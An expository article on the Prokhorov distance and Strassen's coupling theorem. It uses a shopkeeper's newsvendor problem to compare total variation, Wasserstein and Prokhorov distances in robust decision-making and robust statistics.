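# Prokhorov distance and its coupling form in robust decision-making

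## Decisions when the probability distribution is only roughly known

The Prokhorov distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is small when one distribution can be obtained from the other by shifting most draws slightly and perhaps a few by a lot. Statisticians adopted it to make precise the idea that a model is nearly right, and it is now also used in optimisation, pricing and auction theory. In all these uses, someone has to act on probabilities that are only estimates.

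Take a shopkeeper who must order stock before she knows demand. Write x for her order, Z for the demand that turns up, and ℓ(x, Z) for the loss that follows. In the version that Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, use as an example, each unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b:

ℓ(x, Z) = b · max(Z − x, 0) + h · max(x − Z, 0).

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. If the shopkeeper knew the true distribution Q of demand, she would pick the x with the smallest expected loss, E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)]. That x is a quantile of Q. The α-quantile of a distribution is the smallest value q such that a draw is at most q with probability at least α. If demand is 2, 2 or 5 with equal chances, the 0.5-quantile is 2 and the 0.9-quantile is 5. One more unit on the shelf saves b if demand exceeds the order and costs h otherwise, so she should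 add units until the expected saving no longer exceeds the expected cost. This happens at the b/(b + h)-quantile. With b = 3 and h = 1, she orders the 0.75-quantile.

In practice she does not know Q. She has a model P, often just the empirical distribution, which gives each recorded data point the same probability. For example, past demands of 2, 2 and 5 give a P with probability 2/3 on 2 and 1/3 on 5. If she minimises E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] instead of E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)], the action that looks best is likely to be one whose loss P understates. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that different communities have found this bias separately and call it the optimizer's curse or overfitting.

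The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, separate three things that the word "uncertainty" tends to blur. Risk is an unknown outcome with known probabilities. Ambiguity is not knowing how much weight to give to each of several models. Misspecification is a flaw of unknown form in the model's own probabilities, and the shopkeeper with her three data points certainly has that trouble. One response is to replace the single model by an ambiguity set, that is, a set 𝒫 of distributions that she regards as possible, and to choose the action whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest:

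minimise over x the largest value of E_P′[ℓ(x, Z)] among all P′ in 𝒫.

Distributionally robust optimisation deals with decisions in which the probability distribution is only roughly known. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 solved the newsvendor problem for a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Its usual philosophical support is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with unknown proportions, even though the second might offer better odds. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later gave axioms under which a person ranks actions by their worst expected utility over a set of distributions.

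Planning for the worst case can make decisions too cautious. Hansen and Sargent warn that considering only bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in ordinary conditions. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst case is the single worst outcome and the probabilities no longer matter. The choice of distributions in the set therefore matters a great deal. Scarf's set fixes the mean and variance, which very different distributions can share. Much later work therefore uses a ball, the set of all distributions within some radius of the model P. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists balls built from the Wasserstein distance and from divergences of the Kullback–Leibler family as the canonical choices. A radius such as 0.04 has meaning only relative to the chosen distance.

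### Couplings and distances

Some distances between distributions are defined using a distance between outcomes. For demand, the natural choice is the absolute difference |z − z′|. For a buyer's values for several goods, Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2019), in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence*, add up the absolute differences for each good, so the value pairs (3, 5) and (3.5, 4) are 1.5 apart. A distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible outcomes. The simplest distribution, a point mass, puts all of it on one outcome.

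A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the change in its input, for some fixed L. The newsvendor loss with b = 3 and h = 1 is Lipschitz in demand with L = 3, since a one-unit change in demand Z changes the loss by at most 3. A penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 when demand passes 10 is not Lipschitz for any L, because an arbitrarily small step across 10 changes it by 1.

Two distributions P and Q can be compared using a coupling, which is a joint distribution of two random quantities X and Y where X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q. Two fair coins, for example, have many couplings. They disagree half the time if they are tossed independently, but never if the second coin always copies the first, and in both cases each coin is still fair. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand and a coupling as a plan for moving the sand from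 one pile to form the other.

Total variation distance has two equivalent definitions. In terms of events, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 have total variation 0.1. In terms of couplings, it is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that X and Y are unequal. One direction of the equivalence takes a line: for any event B,

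P(B) − Q(B) ≤ Pr(X in B and Y not in B) ≤ Pr(X ≠ Y),

so no coupling can make the draws unequal less often than the events differ. For the other direction one needs a coupling that leaves in place all the mass that P and Q share. For the coins, draw a number V uniformly between 0 and 1, call the first coin heads if V < 0.5 and the second heads if V < 0.6. They disagree only when V falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1.

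The coupling form also shows why total variation is useful to a decision-maker. If all losses lie between 0 and M, the expected losses of any action under P and Q differ by at most M times the total variation, even if the loss function is not smooth. This is because the loss can change only when the coupled draws from P and Q differ, and then by at most M.

The Wasserstein distance between distributions P and Q is the smallest average distance between coupled draws, taken over all couplings. Point masses at 3 and 5 have Wasserstein distance 2. A distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 10 lies 0.5 from one with half at 1 and half at 10, because the best plan moves half the mass by one unit. When the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, the expected losses under P and Q differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. A variant, W∞, replaces the average with the smallest bound that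 holds for all coupled draws with probability one, so it depends only on the farthest that any mass must move, however little mass that is.

### A model that differs only by rounding

Suppose that true demand, in thousands of units, follows the uniform distribution Q on the interval from 0 to 1. The shopkeeper's model P puts probability 1/100 on each of the values 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00. P is the distribution of a draw from Q rounded up to two decimals.

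The model is excellent for her purposes. Both distributions have a 0.75-quantile of 0.75 and give an expected loss of 0.375 for ordering 0.75. Rounding up gives a coupling that moves a draw by at most 0.01 and by 0.005 on average, and no coupling has a smaller average, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.005 and W∞ is 0.01. For any other order, the two expected losses therefore differ by at most 3 × 0.005 = 0.015.

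The total variation between P and Q is nevertheless 1, the largest value it can take. The set of the hundred grid values has probability 1 under P but probability 0 under Q, because a hundred single points have no length. Recording demand to six decimals instead of two would not reduce the distance, because a million points have no length either. In any coupling, a draw from Q therefore differs from the draw from P with probability 1, however close the two are.

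If the ambiguity set is a total variation ball around P, any radius below 1 excludes the true distribution. At radius 1 the ball includes every distribution on the interval, and the lowest loss the shopkeeper can guarantee is 0.75, twice the actual loss.

The example also shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose she orders 0.75, demand is no longer assumed to have an upper limit, and the ball around P has radius 0.04.

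- In Wasserstein distance the worst expected loss over the ball is 0.375 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.495, and the ball contains Q.
- In total variation the worst expected loss is infinite, since 4% of the mass may go to an arbitrarily large demand. The ball still does not contain Q.
- In Kullback–Leibler divergence from P the worst loss cannot exceed 0.75, because the ball contains only distributions on the same hundred grid values. Q is not among them.

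Total variation is defensible here because it covers every bounded loss, including discontinuous ones. Someone who bets that demand will land exactly on a grid value is certain to win under P and never wins under Q, so for that person the two distributions are as different as possible. Most decision-makers face smoother losses, and guarding against total variation makes their decisions much more cautious than they need to be.

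### Point masses, samples and infinite divergences

Rounding is not the only small change that can make total variation large. Brustle and colleagues give a simple example with two point masses, one at A and one at A − ε. The interval from A − ε/2 to A + ε/2 has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so their total variation is 1 however small ε is. In their setting, A is a bidder's value for an item, so a seller whose estimate is off by a hundredth of a cent would have the largest possible error in total variation.

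Let Q be any continuous distribution, meaning one that gives every single point probability zero, and let P be the empirical distribution of n draws from it. The set of observed values has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1 however large n is. Devroye and Györfi (2002) therefore call the empirical distribution a bad estimate in total variation. Smoothing the data into a curve solves this problem for well-behaved distributions, but no method works for all distributions. Devroye and Györfi proved in 1990 that for every sequence of estimators, there is some distribution from which the estimates stay more than 1/4 away in total variation at every sample size. In Wasserstein distance, the empirical distribution does converge to the true one as data accumulate, provided the average distance of a draw from a fixed point is finite.

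The same thing happens with approximations that are widely regarded as good. A binomial distribution, such as the number of heads in n tosses, approaches the normal distribution after rescaling. Yet Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, point out that the total variation distance between the two is 1 for every finite n, because one is discrete and the other continuous. A recent example from queueing is *Formal Approximations of the Transient Distributions of the M/G/1 Workload Process* (2025), which approximates the backlog of a single server by mixtures of uniform distributions over short intervals. If the queue starts from a known backlog, its initial distribution is a point mass, and the initial approximation would already have the maximum total variation error, so the paper uses the Wasserstein distance instead.

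The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, fails more abruptly. It is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability (or density) under the first distribution to that under the second. It is infinite whenever the first distribution gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the second. For the rounded model it is infinite in both directions, because the grid has positive probability only under P and the rest of the interval has positive probability only under Q. Divergence balls therefore exclude all such distributions, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) identifies as a limitation of using them in statistical learning.

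A ball can give a valid guarantee even if it doesn't contain the true distribution. Bennouna and Van Parys report that when the data are clean, independent draws, the worst expected loss over a suitable Kullback–Leibler ball around the empirical distribution is, with high probability, at least as large as the true expected loss, even if the true distribution is continuous and lies outside the ball. Noise in the records destroys this guarantee, because when each observation is slightly off, the worst case over the ball can fall well below the loss the decision-maker actually incurs.

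They contrast noise of this kind with a second fault, where a small fraction of the records is worthless because of typing errors, broken sensors or fake entries. Collecting more data fixes neither fault. The two faults call for opposite kinds of tolerance, as two examples using the uniform distribution Q show. The first rounds every draw up to two decimals. The second leaves the draws unrounded but replaces one in a hundred, picked at random, with 1,000, as if somebody had left out a decimal point.

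| Change made to Q | Total variation | Wasserstein | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draw rounded up to two decimals | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| One draw in 100 replaced by 1,000 | 0.01 | about 10 | about 999 |

Total variation stays small when a few records are bad but can be large when values are rounded, and the Wasserstein distances behave the opposite way. Gibbs and Su cite an example that puts probability 1/n on the value n and the rest on 0. The Wasserstein distance to a point mass at 0 is 1 for every n, although the stray probability shrinks towards zero. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the stray value is real. If a real customer wants a million units, the shopkeeper's expected loss rises by about 30, and she should know about it. If the value is a typing error, she would rather that one record in a hundred did not outweigh the other ninety-nine.

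When a model is only roughly right, a suitable distance between probability distributions must stay small even if nearly all of the probability mass moves slightly and the small remainder moves arbitrarily far. The Russian mathematician Yuri Prokhorov published such a distance in 1956.

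## 1956 to 1968: Prokhorov's distance and Strassen's coupling theorem

For distributions on the real line, a distance of this kind was already about thirty years old. The French mathematician Paul Lévy introduced it in 1925. Write F(x) for the probability that a draw from P is at most x, and G(x) for the same probability under Q. The Lévy distance is the smallest ε for which

G(x − ε) − ε ≤ F(x) ≤ G(x + ε) + ε for every x.

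The condition allows the graph of G to move by ε sideways and by ε up or down. Point masses at 3 and 3.2 have Lévy distance 0.2, because a sideways move of 0.2 lines up their graphs. The distance never exceeds 1, because a vertical move of 1 covers any difference between two probabilities, so point masses at 3 and 5 have distance 1 rather than 2.

Geometrically, the Lévy distance is the side of the largest square, with sides parallel to the axes, that fits between the two graphs when each jump is filled in with a vertical line. For the shopkeeper's rounded demand, the graph of the uniform distribution is a diagonal line and the graph of the model is a staircase just below it. A hundred right triangles with legs of length 0.01 lie between them, and the largest such square that fits in one of these triangles has side 0.005.

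Lévy's distance compares distributions only on events of the form "at most x", so it can be small even when the distributions differ greatly. Let P put probability 1/100 on each of the even numbers 0, 2, ..., 198, and let Q do the same for the odd numbers 1, 3, ..., 199. The two distribution functions never differ by more than 0.01, and the Lévy distance is 0.01. Yet a draw from P is never closer than 1 to a draw from Q.

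Distribution functions also require ordered outcomes. Prokhorov (1956), in *Convergence of Random Processes and Limit Theorems in Probability Theory*, studied random processes, where a single draw is a whole path, such as the backlog of a queue over a day. Paths have no natural order, so "at most x" has no meaning for them. Two paths do have a distance between them, for example the largest gap at any moment. Prokhorov's definition needs only a metric space, a set of outcomes with a distance d(x, y) between any two of them.

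For a set B of outcomes, let B^ε be its ε-neighbourhood, the set of all outcomes whose distance from B is at most ε. The Prokhorov distance between P and Q is the smallest ε for which

P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε) + ε for every set B.

Strictly, "smallest" means the infimum, and B ranges over the Borel sets, the sets to which probability theory assigns probabilities. If the condition used B in place of B^ε, it would define total variation. Widening the set allows mass to move a small distance, and the added ε allows a small share of it to move any distance. In the example with even and odd numbers, if B is the set of even numbers, then P(B) = 1 while Q(B^ε) = 0 for every ε below 1, so the Prokhorov distance is 1. On the real line, the Prokhorov distance is never smaller than the Lévy distance.

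Errors from successive approximations add up at most. If P is within ε₁ of Q and Q is within ε₂ of R, then

P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε₁) + ε₁ ≤ R(B^(ε₁+ε₂)) + ε₁ + ε₂,

so P is within ε₁ + ε₂ of R.

### Weak convergence

Many limit theorems for probability distributions establish only weak convergence. A sequence P₁, P₂, ... converges weakly to P if the expected value of f under Pₙ converges to its expected value under P for every bounded continuous function f. For example, point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... converge weakly to a point mass at 0, although their total variation distance from it is always 1. The central limit theorem is a statement of weak convergence, and so is its extension to processes, in which the path of a suitably rescaled random walk approaches Brownian motion, a continuous random path.

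Prokhorov's distance measures how far Pₙ is from P, which weak convergence alone does not. On a separable metric space, Pₙ converges weakly to P exactly when the Prokhorov distance between them goes to 0. A space is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the real line.

Major proves both directions in *The relation between the closeness of random variables and their distributions*. Suppose the distances εₙ go to 0, and let B be a closed set. Then Pₙ(B) ≤ P(B^εₙ) + εₙ. The neighbourhoods B^εₙ shrink to B, so lim sup Pₙ(B) ≤ P(B). This inequality holds for every closed set B exactly when Pₙ converges weakly to P.

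For the converse, fix some ε. Separability makes it possible to cut the space into finitely many cells of diameter less than ε, plus a leftover region with probability below ε/2. If the cell boundaries have probability zero under P, weak convergence forces the probability of every cell under Pₙ towards its probability under P. Finitely many cells have only finitely many unions, so from some n onwards every union has the same probability under Pₙ and P to within ε/2. Now take any set B and let U be the union of the cells it touches, including the leftover region if B touches that. Apart from the leftover region, every point of U is within ε of B. Hence

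Pₙ(B) ≤ Pₙ(U) ≤ P(U) + ε/2 ≤ P(B^ε) + ε.

By the law of large numbers, the share of independent draws in each cell converges to the cell's probability, so the empirical distribution converges to the true one in Prokhorov distance with probability one. Unlike convergence in Wasserstein distance, this does not require the average distance of a draw from a fixed point to be finite. Distributions with finitely many outcomes can also approximate any other distribution, because moving all the mass in each cell to one point of that cell, and the leftover mass to any point, gives a distribution within ε of the original.

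### Strassen's theorem

Verifying from the definition that two distributions are close requires checking every set B. In 1965 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that it is enough to find one suitable coupling. His result holds on complete separable metric spaces. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Real numbers, vectors of real numbers and continuous paths over a fixed period form complete separable spaces under the usual distances.

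In its general form the theorem has separate allowances for distance and probability. For any ε ≥ 0 and ρ ≥ 0, these two statements are equivalent:

- P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε) + ρ for every closed set B.
- Some coupling of P and Q satisfies Pr(d(X, Y) > ε) ≤ ρ.

Setting ρ = ε gives the coupling form of the Prokhorov distance, which is the smallest ε for which draws from P and Q can be paired so that they lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0 recovers the two definitions of total variation. Setting ρ = 0 shows that W∞ is at most ε exactly when P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε) for every closed set B. The Prokhorov distance thus combines the movement that W∞ allows with the gross errors that total variation allows.

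Strassen (1965) obtained this form of the distance as a corollary in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. The paper deals more generally with when a joint distribution with given marginal distributions can also have some further property. Its other applications include a test of whether a sequence of distributions could describe a player's successive fortunes in a fair game.

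One direction of the equivalence is short. Suppose that a coupling satisfies Pr(d(X, Y) > ε) ≤ ρ. Whenever X falls in B, either Y lies within ε of X, and so in B^ε, or the two draws are more than ε apart. Therefore

P(B) = Pr(X in B) ≤ Pr(Y in B^ε) + Pr(d(X, Y) > ε) ≤ Q(B^ε) + ρ.

The coupling form also shows that the Prokhorov distance is symmetric. This is not obvious from the definition, because P and Q play different roles in the inequality P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε) + ε, whereas they play the same role in a coupling.

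The theorem guarantees that a suitable pairing exists, not that any physical process links the two sets of draws. The shopkeeper can still reason as if one did, because Major shows that, given a draw X from P and an independent random number, one can construct a Y so that the pair has any desired coupling of P and Q. If P and Q are within ε of each other, she can therefore imagine that demand is first drawn from her model and then changed by at most ε, except with probability at most ε, when the change can be larger.

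### The finite case as a network

The hard direction is to build a coupling from the inequalities. When P and Q have finitely many outcomes, this is a problem about flows in a network. Let P give probability pᵢ to the outcome xᵢ, and let Q give probability qⱼ to yⱼ. The network has a source, a sink, one node for each xᵢ and one for each yⱼ. Pipes run as follows:

- from the source to each xᵢ, with capacity pᵢ;
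- from xᵢ to yⱼ, with unlimited capacity, whenever d(xᵢ, yⱼ) ≤ ε;
- from each yⱼ to the sink, with capacity qⱼ.

A flow from source to sink is a plan for moving part of P's mass onto Q without moving any of it farther than ε. The largest possible flow is the largest share of mass that a coupling can move no farther than ε.

A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, the largest flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. A cut with finite capacity cannot include an unlimited pipe. If it leaves the outcomes in a set A connected to the source, it must therefore sever the pipes from every yⱼ within ε of A to the sink. Such a cut has capacity (1 − P(A)) + Q(A^ε), so

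largest flow = 1 − [largest value of P(A) − Q(A^ε) over all sets A].

Strassen's condition makes the bracket at most ρ, so some flow carries at least 1 − ρ of the mass between points at most ε apart. The remaining mass, at most ρ on each side, can be paired in any way. This gives a coupling of P and Q whose draws are more than ε apart with probability at most ρ.

Major describes the same problem in terms of depots with stocks and plants with demands, where roads connect only some depots to some plants. If all outcomes have equal probability, it becomes the marriage problem from combinatorics. A set of n girls can be paired with n boys they know exactly when every group of girls together knows at least as many boys as the group has members. Major credits the connection to Richard Dudley's work.

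Major extends the result from finite distributions to general ones by cutting the space into small cells, as before, and applying the finite result to the cells. This gives couplings that satisfy Pr(d(X, Y) > ε + η) ≤ ρ + η for every η > 0. On a complete separable space, some sequence of these couplings with η going to 0 converges to a coupling that satisfies the bound with η = 0. Dudley showed in 1968 that the coupling form of the Prokhorov distance holds on every separable space. If the space is not complete, there may be no coupling that satisfies the bound with η = 0, but there is still one for every η > 0.

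The finite problem is also a linear programme, because it minimises a linear quantity, the probability of a long move, under linear constraints. Every linear programme has a dual, and solving the dual here means finding the set A that violates the inequality most. Schay (1974), in *Nearest Random Variables with Given Distributions*, used this duality to prove Strassen's theorem in a new way. Jaffe and Raban (2025), in *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem Beyond Regular Orders*, extend Strassen's related duality for ordered outcomes to less regular orders, such as "eventually at least as large" between sequences. They also give examples in which no coupling reaches the optimum.

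### Computing the distance between two samples

Gibbs and Su describe the Prokhorov distance as not easy to compute, and for general distributions that is right. For two finite samples, the network gives an exact method. Let ρ(ε) be the smallest probability of a move longer than ε, which is 1 minus the largest flow. As ε grows, more pipes open and ρ(ε) falls in steps. The Prokhorov distance is the point where the falling ρ(ε) meets the rising ε, or

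the smallest value of max(ε, ρ(ε)) over all ε ≥ 0.

Suppose the shopkeeper recorded demands of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90 (in thousands of units) in one week and 0.25, 0.35, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 in the next. Each record has probability 0.2. With ε = 0.05, she can match 0.20 with 0.25, 0.30 with 0.35, 0.80 with 0.85 and 0.90 with 0.95. This leaves the old 0.40 unmatched, so ρ(0.05) = 0.2. ρ(ε) stays at 0.2 until ε reaches 0.3, when she can match 0.40 with 0.70. The Prokhorov distance is therefore 0.2.

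The set B = {0.20, 0.30, 0.40} shows that the distance is at least 0.2. B has probability 0.6 in the first week. For ε below 0.3, its neighbourhood contains only the records 0.25 and 0.35 from the second week, which have probability 0.4. Hence 0.6 ≤ 0.4 + ε, so ε must be at least 0.2. The smallest cut always gives such a set, so the computation produces both a coupling that proves the upper bound on the distance and a set that proves the lower bound.

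The value of ρ(ε) can change only where ε equals the distance between a record in one sample and a record in the other. Two samples of 1,000 have at most a million such distances. Since ρ(ε) falls as ε rises, a binary search over the sorted distances finds where the two cross in about twenty flow computations.

For distributions with infinitely many outcomes, Major warns that checking the inequality for every closed set is generally no simpler than constructing a coupling directly. In practice, one guesses a coupling that gives a good upper bound and a set that gives a good lower bound, and hopes the two bounds match.

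### The rounded model again

They do meet for the shopkeeper's rounded model, where Q is again uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and P puts probability 1/100 on each of 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00.

For the lower bound, let B be the whole grid, so that P(B) = 1. When ε is at most 0.005, the neighbourhoods of different grid points do not overlap. Each of the 99 points from 0.01 to 0.99 has a neighbourhood of length 2ε. The point 1.00 has only ε, because its neighbourhood stops at the end of the interval. Together they have length 199ε, and the condition P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε) + ε becomes

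1 ≤ 199ε + ε = 200ε,

so ε ≥ 0.005.

The upper bound comes from a coupling that rounds each draw from Q to the nearest grid value. Draws below 0.005 would round to 0, which is not on the grid, so the coupling sends them to 1.00 instead. Every grid value then receives probability 0.01, with 1.00 receiving 0.005 from the draws just below it and 0.005 from the bottom of the interval. Draws from 0.005 upwards move by at most 0.005, so the probability of moving farther than that is exactly 0.005. The Prokhorov distance is therefore 0.005. By the same calculation, rounding to six decimals gives 0.0000005, while total variation stays at 1.

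A different coupling, rounding every draw up, minimises the average distance. It pairs the draws by rank, smallest with smallest, which on the real line always gives the Wasserstein distance, here 0.005. But rounding up moves draws by as much as 0.01, and by more than ε with probability 1 − 100ε. That probability is at most ε only if ε ≥ 1/101, or about 0.0099. The coupling that sends the bottom of the interval to the top gives a smaller Prokhorov bound, but its average move is about 0.0075.

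The Prokhorov distance also stays small for the two faults that Bennouna and Van Parys contrast, even if both occur. In the last row of the table, every draw is rounded up, and then one in a hundred, picked at random, is replaced with 1,000.

| Change made to Q | Total variation | Wasserstein | Prokhorov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draw rounded up to two decimals | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One draw in 100 replaced by 1,000 | 0.01 | about 10 | 0.01 |
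| Both | 1 | about 10 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the obvious coupling moves a draw by at most 0.01, except with probability 0.01, so the distance is at most 0.01. The altered distribution puts probability 0.01 on the point 1,000 and Q puts none near it, so the distance is also at least 0.01.

### The unit of measurement

The Prokhorov distance depends on the unit of measurement because the same ε limits both a distance between outcomes and a probability. If the shopkeeper counts demand in single units instead of thousands, the interval runs from 0 to 1,000 and the grid points are 10 apart. The grid's neighbourhood then has probability 199ε/1,000, and the condition becomes 1 ≤ 0.199ε + ε. The distance rises from 0.005 to about 0.83, although only the unit has changed.

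The difference arises because a change of unit stretches the graph of ρ(ε) horizontally but not vertically, which moves the point where ρ(ε) = ε. A Prokhorov radius is therefore clear only when the unit is stated, and a sensible unit makes a move of 0.01 about as troublesome as a 1% chance of gross error. Later work avoids this problem by choosing ε and ρ separately.

### Comparison with total variation and Wasserstein distance

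The Prokhorov distance is never larger than total variation, because if a coupling's draws are unequal with probability at most ε, they are more than ε apart with probability at most ε.

The Prokhorov distance equals total variation when distinct outcomes are always farther apart than the Prokhorov distance. Two draws within this distance of each other must then be the same, so the best coupling makes the draws unequal with probability no greater than the Prokhorov distance, and total variation cannot be larger. For example, the two are equal if demand is always a whole number and distance is measured in single items, since different outcomes are at least 1 apart and neither the Prokhorov distance nor total variation exceeds 1.

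With the Wasserstein distance, Gibbs and Su prove a pair of inequalities that generalise an earlier result by the Swiss statistician Peter Huber:

Prokhorov² ≤ Wasserstein ≤ (diameter + 1) × Prokhorov,

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two outcomes. For the left inequality, write W for the Wasserstein distance and take a coupling whose average distance is W. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average W exceeds √W with probability at most W/√W = √W. Hence √W is a valid ε, and the Prokhorov distance is at most √W.

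To prove the right-hand inequality, let ε be the Prokhorov distance and take a coupling whose draws are more than ε apart with probability at most ε. Pairs within ε of each other contribute at most ε to the average distance, and the other pairs contribute at most the diameter times ε.

In the rounding example the diameter is 1, and the inequalities become 0.000025 ≤ 0.005 ≤ 0.01. Neither bound can be improved much in general. Moving a tenth of a point mass from 0 to 0.1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 and a Prokhorov distance of 0.1, so the left inequality is an equality. For the right inequality, suppose the possible outcomes run from 0 to D, and one distribution is a point mass at 0 while the other puts probability 1 − ε on the value ε and probability ε on D. The Prokhorov distance is then ε and the Wasserstein distance is ε(D + 1 − ε), which is only ε² below the upper bound.

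If outcomes are bounded, the two distances therefore go to 0 together, and both describe weak convergence. If outcomes are unbounded, only the left inequality is useful. In the earlier example with probability 1/n on the value n, the Prokhorov distance from the point mass at 0 is 1/n, which goes to 0, but the Wasserstein distance does not.

### What closeness guarantees for a decision

Suppose that a loss ℓ is Lipschitz with constant L and that its largest and smallest values differ by at most M. If P and Q are within Prokhorov distance ε, then

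|E_P[ℓ] − E_Q[ℓ]| ≤ (L + M)ε.

Take a coupling of P and Q whose draws are more than ε apart with probability at most ε. When the draws are within ε of each other, the losses differ by at most Lε. Otherwise they differ by at most M, which adds at most Mε to the average difference. With separate allowances, ε for distance and ρ for probability, the same argument gives the bound Lε + Mρ, which does not depend on the unit of measurement.

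The bound holds for every action whose loss satisfies the two conditions, so it also limits the extra expected loss from acting on the wrong model. Suppose the shopkeeper orders x, which is best under P, while y would be best under Q. The expected loss of x is at most (L + M)ε higher under Q than under P. Under P, x is at least as good as y, and the expected loss of y is at most (L + M)ε higher under P than under Q. Under Q, her expected loss from ordering x is therefore at most 2(L + M)ε higher than from ordering y.

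This is most useful when small and gross errors occur together. Suppose that demand is uniform, but her records round every figure up and replace one in a hundred with 1,000. Suppose also that her loss is capped at 3, perhaps by a contract. With b = 3 and h = 1, the cap changes nothing for demands and orders between 0 and 1, and L and M are both 3. The total variation distance between the truth and the records is 1, which gives an error bound of 3, and the Wasserstein distance gives a bound of about 30. Neither is informative, since no loss exceeds 3. The Prokhorov distance is 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.06.

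For an order of 0.75, the true expected loss is 0.375, and under the flawed records it is about 0.401. This gap is less than half of what the bound allows. Every order from 0.75 to 0.76 is optimal under the flawed records, and the worst of these gives the shopkeeper a regret of 0.0002, while the guarantee allows 0.12. But the bound has to cover every loss with the same L and M, and for some losses it is nearly exact. For example, suppose the loss is 3z for z up to 1 and 3 beyond that. One distribution is a point mass at 0, and the other puts probability 0.99 on the value 0.01 and 0.01 on the value 1. Their Prokhorov distance is 0.01, and their expected losses are 0 and 0.0597.

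By the same inequality, the worst expected loss of an action over a Prokhorov ball of radius ε around the model P is at most (L + M)ε above its expected loss under P. Kuhn and colleagues call the search for this worst distribution nature's subproblem. Nature can shift every draw by ε in the harmful direction and also move a share ε of the probability mass to the worst outcome. If the loss has no upper limit, M is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound.

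### Losses that jump

The guarantee also fails if the loss jumps. Suppose the shopkeeper pays a penalty of 1 whenever demand exceeds 1 and nothing otherwise. Let P be a point mass at 0.99 and Q a point mass at 1.01. Their Prokhorov distance is 0.02, but her expected loss is 0 under P and 1 under Q. As the two masses approach 1 from opposite sides, the distance shrinks to 0, but the losses still differ by 1. The Wasserstein distance has the same weakness, since it is also 0.02 here. The total variation distance is 1, and its bound of M × 1 = 1 is exact.

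What remains true follows directly from Prokhorov's definition. Taking B to be the demands above 1,

Q(Z > 1) ≤ P(Z ≥ 1 − ε) + ε.

The chance of a penalty under Q is at most ε more than the model's chance of an outcome within ε of a penalized one. In the example, the model is certain to produce such an outcome, so the inequality gives no useful bound. If the model instead has a density that never exceeds c, the strip of width ε below the threshold has probability at most cε under the model. The chance of a penalty then differs between P and Q by at most (1 + c)ε, a bound that Gibbs and Su also report for the Lévy distance. The uniform distribution has c = 1 and lies 0.005 from its rounded version, so their chances of exceeding any given threshold differ by at most 0.01. The difference comes arbitrarily close to 0.01 for thresholds just below a grid value.

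In a related result, Major proves that if Pₙ converges weakly to P, and a function is continuous except on a set of outcomes with probability zero under P, then the distribution of the function's value under Pₙ converges weakly to its distribution under P. The distribution of a penalty with a threshold at 1 therefore converges as long as P puts zero probability on exactly 1.

A bounded density helps with a single threshold because little probability can lie in the thin strip around the threshold. It does not help with events that have boundaries everywhere, such as the earlier bet that demand will land exactly on a grid value. The points within 0.005 of the grid make up 99.5% of the interval, so a shift of at most 0.005 would put nearly any demand on the grid.

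## From 1971: robust statistics and the dispute over risk measures

Statisticians face the shopkeeper's problem when they choose a formula for summarising data. They usually pick the one that works best under a model, most often the normal distribution, but the model is never exactly right. In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey showed how much a slight error in the model can matter. He compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the data from their mean. If the data are exactly normal, the mean absolute deviation needs about 14% more observations to be equally precise. Tukey then supposed that a few random observations come from a normal distribution three times as wide. In the second edition of *Robust Statistics*, which Huber first published in 1981, Huber and Ronchetti report that two such observations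 in 1,000 are enough to eliminate the standard deviation's advantage. If 5% of the data come from the wider distribution, the standard deviation needs twice as many observations as the mean absolute deviation to be equally precise.

Real data often contain far more than two bad records in 1,000. Frank Hampel's *Robust Estimation* (1973) cites a spot check of medical records in one clinic that found 8–12% gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes. It also cites a study of seismogram readings that found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values seem to be typical.

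Peter Huber proposed a model of such data in 1964. If P is the ideal distribution, the data come from

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH,

where ε is small and H can be any distribution. Each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and otherwise can be anything. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to hold approximately.

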